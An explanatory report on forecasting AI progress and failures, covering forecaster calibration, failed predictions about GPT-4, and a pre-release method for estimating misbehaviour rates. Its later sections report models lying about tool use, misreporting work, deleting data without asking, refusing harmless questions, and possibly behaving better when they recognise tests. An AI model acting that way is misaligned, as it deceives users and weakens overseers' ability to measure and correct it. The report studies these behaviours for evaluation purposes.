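In the 2025 survey, respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and about four in ten did.

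| Question | Share of 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Public concern about AI | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| AI company revenue | 57.7% |

The average for the five benchmarks is 81%, but this is limited evidence of excellent calibration because more than a hundred people were forecasting the same five numbers. One person forecasting five hundred different numbers would provide much stronger evidence. If Cybench scores had stalled at 62%, nearly all the Cybench intervals would probably have been right, and the group would have looked too cautious. The people who gave intervals may also have thought harder about their uncertainty than those who didn't.

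Carlini (2025) found much worse calibration without waiting for any results. He asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One was what percentage of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. The intervals for this question were so narrow and scattered that no value lay inside more than half of them, so at least half will be wrong whatever the result. Readers could have answered "between 0% and 100%", but some set their upper limit below 50%, which the best model had probably already passed when they answered.

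Carlini found the same overconfidence across all his questions, both among people who expected very little from AI and among those who expected a great deal. His respondents were forecasting two to five years ahead, while those in the 2025 survey were forecasting one year ahead. This may explain part of the contrast between the results, because people seem to widen their intervals too little when they forecast further ahead.

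### Does accuracy over one year carry over to longer forecasts?

Respondents to the 2025 survey who expected human-level machine intelligence earlier did about as well over one year as those who expected it later, so their scores can't show whose date is right. The median respondent was about right on benchmarks and expected human-level machine intelligence in 2030, but the AI Futures Project calls it naive to infer from this that the world may be on track for 2030.

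The Forecasting Research Institute did a similar test with the 2022 tournament, comparing participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently give high or low estimates of risk.

This can happen because people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. A large part of their disagreement is over how well benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI, which a correct forecast of FrontierMath doesn't settle. Even within a year, forecasters can be accurate about benchmarks without being accurate about AI's wider effects. In the 2025 survey, the crowd was nearly perfect on FrontierMath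 but missed revenue by almost half.

Long-range forecasts also change a lot when new evidence arrives. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in his group, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers entirely before 2029. By November, mainly because of METR's estimate, he and all his co-authors thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. The LEAP panel's forecasts have changed much less. In spring 2026 its median expert still gave 2050 as the year when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

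## Can people predict which tasks the next model will fail?

Naming a task that the next model will fail is harder than predicting its average score. Many people tried in the months before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and some gave probabilities. Several named tasks that GPT-4 could do, and many of the other predictions were never settled.

### Averages and single tasks

Suppose a benchmark has 400 tasks and the next model has an 80% chance of success on each, independently of the others. Its expected score is 80%, and its actual score will differ from that by more than 4 percentage points only about one time in twenty. But a forecaster who has to name one task the model will fail has only a 20% chance of being right.

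Averaging can also hide the forecaster's mistakes. If the model's true chance of success is 95% on half of the tasks and 65% on the other half, a forecaster who swaps the two halves will still correctly predict an average score of 80%, despite being wrong about every task. Errors cancel only when they go in opposite directions. If an unforeseen training method improves results on every task, the predicted average will be too low as well, which is part of what happened with MATH in 2022.

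### Why "cannot" is hard to confirm

Let *pₛ* be the model's success rate with set-up *s*, meaning one choice of prompt, tools, number of attempts and compute, and let *r* be the rate that counts as being able to do the task. Then

- "can" means that *pₛ* ≥ *r* for at least one reasonable set-up
- "cannot" means that *pₛ* < *r* for every reasonable set-up

A forecast that a model cannot do a task is wrong if any set-up works, so confirming it would require ruling out every set-up, and testers can only try a few. Even for a single set-up, repeated failures don't rule out success. If a model fails 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a developer who generated a thousand answers and checked them with a program would expect about 30 correct ones.

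Forecasters ran into this problem on LessWrong, an online forum with many members interested in AI. In *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?*, a thread from the GPT-3 period, one commenter asked, "How do we know if we have given it 'the right prompt'?" In an August 2022 thread, *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do*, a commenter gave odds of 12 to 1 that GPT-4 could not beat them at chess, and defined the test unusually carefully. GPT-4 would count as able if anybody could find an honest program that turned the moves so far into a prompt, turned GPT-4's reply into a move, and won. This definition is fair, but it makes the prediction almost impossible to confirm, because someone might always write a better program. After GPT-4 came out, the commenter said they had not tested it yet.

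A prompt can also contain too much of the answer. Another commenter in the 2022 thread objected to rephrasing a question until GPT-3 got it right. At the extreme, the person who writes the prompt has solved the task and the model only copies out the answer.

Whether a model fails a task also depends on how many attempts it gets. One forecaster gave a 95% probability to the claim that an AI researcher would "always" consider GPT-4's ideas for improving itself very unlikely to work. A critic replied that a single good idea would refute this, and that GPT-4 would eventually produce one. The forecaster answered that "always" meant ten ideas out of ten, and that a model with fewer than 1 valuable idea in 200 would not be worth using to generate them. If 1 idea in 200 is good, the chance that ten ideas are all bad is 0.995¹⁰, or 95%. But if the same model produces 200 ideas, there is a 63% chance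 that at least one is good.

Claims about reliability have the opposite asymmetry, because one failure refutes "the model always succeeds" and no number of successes can prove it. Several of the arguments about GPT-4 arose because "can't" may mean either that a model never succeeds or that it doesn't succeed every time.

### Eight predictions about GPT-4

The 2022 thread is useful because commenters returned to it after GPT-4's release and posted their tests. The table shows eight predictions from the thread about what the model would be unable to do.

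| GPT-4 will be unable to... | Stated probability | What commenters found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play an unfamiliar board game, about as complex as chess, as well as an average human beginner | 90% | Poor play in two simpler games | Never properly tested |
| Reverse short strings of text | 65% | Mostly correct | Forecaster conceded |
| Multiply five-digit numbers | None | Wrong with one prompt, right with another | Depends on the prompt |
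| Reliably count a word's occurrences in a sentence, except perhaps below ten | Over 60% | Correct when the count was five | Never properly tested |
| Give today's date | 90%, then 80% | Correct | Forecaster conceded |
| Play Twenty Questions without changing the secret object | None | No test posted | Never tested |
| Recognise pictures made of text characters | 85% | Correct roughly 20% of the time | Depends on the success rate required |
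| Write limericks that reliably rhyme and scan | 80% | Good, but not reliably so | Forecaster claimed success |

Only three of the predictions with probabilities were judged right or wrong, and two of those were wrong. Their average Brier score is 0.37, worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% each time, though three cases are too few to prove much.

The forecaster lowered the probability for the date prediction from 90% to 80% after a commenter pointed out that Google's LaMDA could already look things up on the web. The prediction failed because OpenAI included the date in the text that the model receives before a conversation, a change that had little to do with the model's abilities. Another commenter had said in advance that such a fix would be "totally uninteresting". Whether the fix should count depends on whether "GPT-4" means the neural network or the whole product.

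Shortly before GPT-4's release, the forecaster who had predicted that it would fail to reverse strings clarified the prediction. GPT-4 would be unable to reverse strings of 100 characters consistently, even if it reasoned step by step, but success at 50 characters would not be very surprising. Commenters then reported that GPT-4 had correctly reversed a sentence of 76 characters, while a version in Microsoft's Bing Chat had made two small mistakes on the same sentence. After more successes, the forecaster wrote, "Calling my prediction a miss." The forecaster conceded more than the evidence required, because a few successes don't show that a model is consistent.

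GPT-4 got 12,345 × 13,579 wrong when a commenter asked it to work step by step. Another commenter split the work into three prompts, telling GPT-4 to multiply one digit at a time, check the results, add the right number of zeros and sum the results one by one. GPT-4 then gave the correct answer, 167,632,755. This is weak evidence against the forecaster's prediction that GPT-4 would fail even with step-by-step reasoning, because the human supplied the method and one correct answer is not enough to estimate a success rate. The earlier thread has a better version of the prediction, that GPT-4 would not exceed 90% accuracy on multiplying five- or six-digit numbers, which someone could have tested with a few hundred multiplications.

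The forecast about word counting excluded single-digit counts, but the test sentence contained the word "all" only five times, so the test did not check the forecast. The forecaster asked about larger numbers, and nobody replied.

In Twenty Questions, one player secretly chooses an object and the other tries to identify it with yes/no questions. The forecaster expected GPT-4 to answer without choosing an object, then make one up at the end to fit its answers. An ordinary game can't reveal this, because the object will seem consistent with the answers either way. A tester would have to ask for the object at the start in one copy of the conversation and at the end in another, then compare the two. The prediction excluded models with external memory. A newer model that reasons in writing before it answers could note the object there, if its developer keeps that text for later turns.

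For the board game, commenters tried much simpler substitutes. In one, two players take turns removing either one pebble or two adjacent pebbles from a 2 × 2 grid, and whoever takes the last pebble wins. The second player can always win, by taking the diagonally opposite pebble if the first player takes one, or both remaining pebbles if the first player takes two. GPT-4 wrongly answered that the first player can force a win. A commenter later reported that it "solves it fine now" but posted an answer with the same mistake, which someone else corrected. So a person who can't do a task may also misjudge whether the model has done it. Settling the original prediction would have required a new game and a group of human beginners, which nobody arranged.

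Other evidence can show that a prediction was very likely wrong even if nobody runs the agreed test. In the earlier thread, a commenter predicted that GPT-4 would fail to answer more than half of the end-of-chapter questions in school science textbooks, even after reading the chapters. Testers could discard up to three nonsense replies per question, then had to accept the first reply that looked like an answer. No commenter ran this test, but *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them*, a blog post from April 2023, notes that OpenAI reported the highest possible grade for GPT-4 on the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high school students take for university credit.

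Some of these predictions now look dated. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models, without tools, on tasks that are easy for people. On the mathematical and symbolic tasks, which include editing strings and simple arithmetic, the models answered about 98% of the original questions correctly on a single try. A model that can run Python code can also reverse a string, multiply large numbers or count words exactly, but the forecasters for strings and multiplication had explicitly excluded running code.

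### Two broader predictions

Gary Marcus, a scientist and author who has long criticised language models, made seven predictions in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, a post on BLOG@CACM. They concern general weaknesses rather than particular tasks, and he gave no probabilities.

Three of Marcus's predictions largely held. GPT-4 still made foolish mistakes that were hard to anticipate, it still invented facts, and developers still could not make it follow human values reliably. But these predictions were easy to confirm. For example, Marcus wrote that some of GPT-4's advice would be "head-scratchingly bad", which a single bad answer would confirm. A forecast of how often GPT-4 would give bad advice would have been a stronger test, because the actual rate could have proved it wrong.

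Marcus also predicted that GPT-4 would solve many items from earlier benchmarks but stumble on longer and more complex reasoning. This was a fair description of GPT-4, although he set no threshold. His prediction about medicine was harder to get wrong, because he expected GPT-4 either to resist answering or to produce dangerous nonsense "occasionally".

He was right that GPT-4 would not be a general intelligence that could take on any task, drive a car reliably or run a versatile household robot, though few people had expected it to. He also predicted that GPT-4 could not beat Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, without external aids. This is the easiest of his claims to test because it specifies an opponent.

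Marcus's prediction that people would be unable to connect GPT-4's output reliably to other programs comes closest to failing. Microsoft used a version of GPT-4 in Bing Chat, and newer models operate a command line for hours at a time. But Marcus never said how reliable these systems had to be, so he could reply that they still make mistakes. His last prediction can't be settled yet. He expected developers to move within a decade from pure scaling towards combining language models with other techniques, and historians in 2043 to conclude that the field had relied too heavily on language models. Developers now gain more from post-training and tools, but they apply both to large language models, so both Marcus and those who disagree with him can claim support.

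In *gpt-4 prediction*, the blogger nostalgebraist refused to make predictions about individual tasks, calling such predictions at best "a form of gambling" and warning that if enough people guess, someone will be right by luck and look insightful. The blogger cited the sudden jumps in ability described earlier, as well as research on BIG-Bench in which irrelevant details of phrasing changed the results. The order in which abilities appear also has little to do with how hard they seem to people. GPT-3, for example, needed more scale to learn simple arithmetic than to become a skilled translator.

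The blogger nostalgebraist did not think the failures of earlier GPT models to understand Morse code were enough to predict that GPT-4 would fail too. The prediction was tempting because no GPT model had managed this unimpressive skill, but nostalgebraist expected some larger model to learn it and had no reason to think that model would need to be larger than GPT-4.

The blogger nostalgebraist predicted that GPT-4 would not be very useful, and that for at least a year after its commercial release, businesses would use it for roughly the same kinds and amounts of work as GPT-3. Nostalgebraist argued that nobody knew how to use language models well, and that training them to act as chat assistants hid this problem without solving it. The post deliberately gave no exact criteria for judging the prediction, but it included one test. OpenAI expected dramatic revenue growth in 2023 and 2024, and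 nostalgebraist wrote that either this projection or the prediction would come true, but not both.

By that test, the prediction failed. OpenAI's revenue grew to about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. But that figure includes consumer subscriptions and sales of later models, so it doesn't measure how much businesses changed their use of GPT-4 in its first year. The specific claim is less clearly wrong than the general one. The blogger was right that performance on individual tasks is hard to predict, but the forecast of overall usefulness was no more reliable.

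### Do people know what current models can do?

Forecasters often start from a mistaken idea of what existing models can do. *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, August 2023) is an online game that tests how well people can judge this. Players saw each question and gave the probability that the launch version of GPT-4 had answered it correctly. The 28 questions included finding the best move in tic-tac-toe, drawing the word "hello" and making words from given letters.

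Carlini scored the answers by log-loss, the same measure as a model's training loss, which is lower the more probability the player gave to what actually happened. Answering 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. The average player did worse than that on 26 of the 28 questions, all except a trivial one about a capital city and a calculus problem. The players' average loss across all the questions was about 1.40.

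This is strong evidence that players were overconfident, but weaker evidence that they usually guessed wrong. Log-loss heavily penalizes confident errors, and a player who assigns a 0.1% probability to the actual outcome scores 6.9. If one player in five made that mistake and the other four were confident and right, the average would still be about 1.4. Carlini also invited readers to submit questions that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses, so the game may be harder than a random sample of everyday requests. But many players could already have used the model they were judging, which should make the task easier than judging an unreleased one.

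Some people also base their forecasts on old experience with models. Carlini suggested this as a reason for the very low forecasts of AI programming ability in his later survey, since people who had last tried a model in early 2023 would reasonably remember it as bad at programming.

Other errors come from the way people generalise. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. When people did, their revisions followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict. People were also more likely to revise after a wrong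 answer than after a right one.

These patterns are often sensible for judging a person but can fail for a model. For example, Llama-2 70B solved a problem about saving and spending but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also tracked which position one footballer was playing after a series of swaps, but failed on a nearly identical question about another player. People who had seen the model's correct answer in each pair became more confident that it would get the other question right.

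Vafa and colleagues then compared people's predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. When the two kinds of error counted equally, the beliefs matched GPT-4 best. When users needed to be 99% sure before relying on a model, the beliefs matched GPT-4 worst, because its successes led people to trust it on questions it got wrong. The second result is less certain than the first because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the beliefs in this comparison came from the small language model rather than directly from people.

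### Why people pick the wrong tasks

Most people try to predict the next model's failures by looking at what the current model gets wrong. Several commenters in the 2022 thread tested GPT-3 and posted its mistakes. This is a sensible start, but a mistake by GPT-3 shows only that the task needs a better model, and GPT-4 might be good enough.

The thread's title made this worse because it limited predictions to the *least* impressive thing GPT-4 would be unable to do. Commenters looked for the easiest task they still expected it to fail. They therefore tended to choose tasks close to the limit of its abilities, where a small underestimate is enough to make a prediction wrong. One commenter described the same trade-off by saying that the more confident a forecaster is that GPT-4 will fail a task, the more surprising a success would be. The prediction that GPT-4 would be unable to brush someone's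 teeth was very safe only because GPT-4 has no body.

People also judge tasks by how hard they would be for a person. The forecaster for word counting argued that a two-year-old could count ten things. But Kelly and colleagues found that people and models have trouble with different tasks. Across 19 kinds of simple task, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64, so the kinds that people found easier tended to be harder for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. People found it easy to count objects in pictures and read text in images, but these were among the tasks where models were least accurate. All the candidate questions were written to make models fail, so the correlation may not hold for tasks in general.

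Judging by human difficulty can also make a task seem further off than it is. In *What's the Most Impressive Thing That GPT-4 Could Plausibly Do?*, a companion thread from August 2022, one commenter expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem within five years. Another, with a background in mathematics, replied that this would be shocking even within a decade, and guessed that dominating humanity would be easier for an AI. OpenAI published its result on one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, about four years after the thread.

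Developers make failures harder to predict by working on known weaknesses. The person who predicted poor multiplication in the earlier thread later became less sure, because a developer can easily generate millions of correct examples for training. The forecaster for string reversal made an exception for a model trained specifically on that task. The exception was reasonable, but outsiders can't check whether it applies unless the developer discloses the training data. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google is offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find tasks that leading models still get wrong. Once such a task is public, developers can train on it, so publishing a prediction of failure can help to make it false. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private for a similar reason.

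Forecasters sometimes overestimate future AI, too. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 survey in which AI experts were 90% sure that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds by a date that has since passed, but AI had not done so. Angry Birds must have seemed easier than the survey's other milestones, several of which AI reached on time.

### Failures that persist

Forecasters can more safely predict that the next model will still make *some* mistakes on easy tasks. Humanity's First Exam measures such mistakes with 544 questions in 136 families, each containing one original question and three close variants. In one family, the model has to name the colours of certain letters in a picture of a neon sign. At least three of four human testers solved each original question without tools.

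Kelly and colleagues ran every model six times on each question. Their strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which means 16 correct answers in a row. If *cⱼ* is the number of correct answers out of six on question *j*, the score for the family is the product over the four questions of

C(*cⱼ*, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. A model that is right all 24 times scores 1. One mistake changes one factor from 15/15 to 5/15, so the score falls to one third.

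The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict measure. Small differences in single-try accuracy became large differences on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strict measure, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

Some of these failures happen on the same questions every time. GPT-6.2 Astra had a single-try accuracy of 97.8%. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have had only about a 70% chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row. The actual figure was 92.4%, because most of its mistakes came from about 2% of the questions, which it got wrong almost every time. Someone who knew those questions could predict its failures very well. For the average model, about half of the lost points came from questions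 it always failed and half from questions it sometimes got right.

Finding the stable failures without testing the model is much harder. Among the 12 best models, failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on its close variants. When one of these models failed any question in a family of four variants, it usually failed only one. But different models tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. There were 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts at that variant, compared with 11 wrong answers on the other three combined. A question that many models get wrong is therefore a better candidate for a future failure than one that only a single model gets wrong.

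The exam Kelly and colleagues built also provides a rough test of whether current failures predict future ones. They kept a question only if at least one model from a panel of five, later seven, had failed it at least once in four attempts between May and July 2026. Sixteen of the 18 models they then tested came out after they had finished collecting questions, and the best of these answered nearly all the questions correctly on a single try. This test favours the new models, since one mistake by the weakest model on the panel was enough for a question to qualify. Still, a forecaster who had predicted that the best models at the end of the year would fail these questions would have been wrong about almost all of them.

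Predictions about types of tasks would have done better. Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points, made up 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning did little to fix them. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3.1 on vision. So a forecaster who expects the next model to improve mainly through longer reasoning has some reason to expect weaknesses in vision to last.

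One weakness predicted in the 2022 thread also persists. A commenter had predicted that GPT-4 would overlook an unusual detail in an otherwise ordinary text, such as a café review that mentions in passing that the place is "entirely full of bees". When someone tried this, GPT-4's next review ignored the bees, but the three after it mentioned them as a charming feature. Other commenters doubted that people would do any better, since a human reader might take the line as a joke, so the example was too ambiguous to show whether GPT-4 had made the predicted mistake. Kelly and colleagues found a related error in 8% of wrong answers, in which a model accepted a false premise or gave the standard solution to a famous riddle even though a crucial detail had been changed.

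## Can the failure rate of an unreleased model be predicted?

Shortly before a release, a developer can run the finished model as many times as the budget allows, and no longer has to guess what it can do, as people did with GPT-4. The developer still doesn't know what users will ask for or how often the model will respond badly. The forecast is an estimate of that rate, so no single reply can prove it right or wrong.

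OpenAI can now predict most of the failure rates it tracks in ChatGPT to within a factor of two, although assuming that the rates won't change has worked about as well overall. Forecasts of very rare failures are much less accurate.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 uses on average, and each use is independent. A tester who runs 1,000 trials has about a 99% chance (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no failures. If people then use the model ten million times, they can expect about 100 failures.

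A test with no failures is therefore weak evidence that failures are rare. Those 1,000 trials can't confidently rule out a true rate as high as 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures in ten million uses. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Estimating that rate to within about 20% requires around 100 failures, which would take around ten million trials.

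These figures also hold only if the trials resemble real use. Most safety tests don't, because testers choose prompts that are likely to provoke failures. Such tests help find weaknesses and compare models, but a model that fails on 20% of these prompts might fail on one ordinary request in 1,000 or one in a million.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which uses real conversations instead of invented prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe these steps:

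1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. They cut each one off after a user's message, removing the old model's reply and everything that followed.
2. The candidate model, which OpenAI has not yet released, writes its own reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each behaviour, the researchers fix the instructions for a grader, another language model that decides whether a reply shows it. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
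5. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

If the grader flags 20 of 200,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 10 in 100,000. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all lies, the forecast and the measured rate will both be half the true rate, so the forecast will still look accurate.

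Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample leaves out ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, programs that call the model directly and conversations with attached files. Of the 20 behaviours they tracked, 11 involve harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty.

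The researchers registered forecasts only for GPT-5.4. They registered the first ones on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### Direction and size

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know first which problems will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's ordinary evaluations, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that earlier models had handled badly. Both methods covered nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases. In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

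Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concern extremist content, where it recorded no failures by any model and so predicted no change. Without those cases, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 correct predictions out of 10 against 7. Counting them as errors is still reasonable, because an evaluation that never records a failure can't show a developer that the real rate is about to rise.

The simulation also predicts the size of each rate. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the real rate, and the median error was a factor of about 1.5. The table shows five of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

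| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It did worst on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

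Reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast would have worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average log-loss was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates (on a logarithmic scale) over the three releases. Much of this correlation arises because some behaviours are always far more common than others. On the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

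The simulation is more useful when behaviour changes a lot. It beat the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. But developers can't know in advance which categories will change a lot, so they can't use the simulation only where it works best.

The simulation also gave better estimates of size than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories. Challenging Prompts is a weak baseline for this comparison because scores on hard prompts are not rates in ordinary use. The researchers had to convert the scores to rates by fitting a line to only three earlier models in each category. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected an error in the conversion, which reduced the number of categories where the simulation did better from 8 to 6.

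### Sources of error

To find out why some forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again inside the simulation. In a perfect simulation, the resulting rates would match those in real use, apart from chance. They often didn't, and this mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that produced the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since dealt with this difference.

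Changes in what users asked for mattered less, at least between models as similar as these. A model with new abilities could attract requests that no old conversation contains. The simulation also produces only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users adapt to the new model during a conversation. Real rates drift even while the model stays the same. In a typical category, they varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore reduce the error.

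OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has the same limit and a short track record. It would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but the researchers ran it after the release, and that behaviour was fairly common.

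Models often recognise ordinary tests and may then behave differently, a serious problem that the simulation avoids. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from a test, it classified 99% to 100% of those from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

### Agents and imitated tools

Tests are harder to make realistic when the model works as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and OpenAI can't safely test an unreleased model on live systems because it might damage them. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

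A judge model was shown a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

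OpenAI now publishes results from the method when it releases models. For example, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.056% of the model's replies would potentially break the rules on harassment. The real rate should be lower, because ChatGPT has other safeguards that the simulation leaves out. OpenAI also warns that the method is experimental and that its estimates sometimes have significant biases.

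OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 internal coding tasks. The grader flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference, but Astra may have behaved better because it suspected a test. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This supports the ranking of the two models, but comparing two simulations can't show how close either model's rate is to its rate in real use.

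Newer models may also be harder to grade. The graders detect many kinds of dishonesty by reading a model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside evaluators can't repeat this with OpenAI's conversations, which are private. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat instead, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. They had newer models answer 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT use. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. When two models were compared, the WildChat results correctly predicted which would do better in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give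 50%.

That is a good result for conversations two to three years old, but it is an average, and some of the errors were large. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. If the forecast is 10 in 100,000, the actual rate could therefore easily be 1 or 100 in 100,000.

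Predictions based on WildChat were worst for six behaviours related to agent work, such as claiming to have finished a task. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, so they give few chances for such failures. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these six behaviours as for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight forms of misalignment, which include these six. It is more credible that the errors are larger for the six behaviours than that they are 37 times as large.

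Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0, and accuracy fell most on whether the model concealed its uncertainty. To make a real forecast, outsiders would also need access to the model before its release. Without that, they can use WildChat only to audit and compare released models.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

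Deployment Simulation counts bad replies, so it provides very little information about a failure that never appears in the sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by estimating its elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour in question. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query it has refused a hundred times may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. The researchers can estimate this probability by sampling many replies or, with much less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular bad reply.

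Much of the risk usually comes from a few unusually effective queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches, so *Q*(1,000) is roughly the highest probability to expect among 1,000 queries. A developer can measure *Q*(1,000), but needs to know *Q*(*n*) for the far larger number of queries that users will send.

To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with questions such as how high the worst flood in a century will be. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the ordinary values look like. The researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log(*p*)), and assume that the highest scores follow the pattern called Gumbel. The top score then rises by the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold.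 In terms of the probabilities themselves, this means

−log *Q*(*n*) = *An*⁻ᵇ

The researchers fit the positive constants *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's pass rates on programming problems has the same form, with compute in place of the number of queries.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *Q*(100) is 10⁻⁶ and *Q*(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. It falls to about 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000, a probability of 1.7%. So even if a tester sees no failure in 1,000 queries, the worst of 100,000 queries would probably produce a failure about once in 60 attempts.

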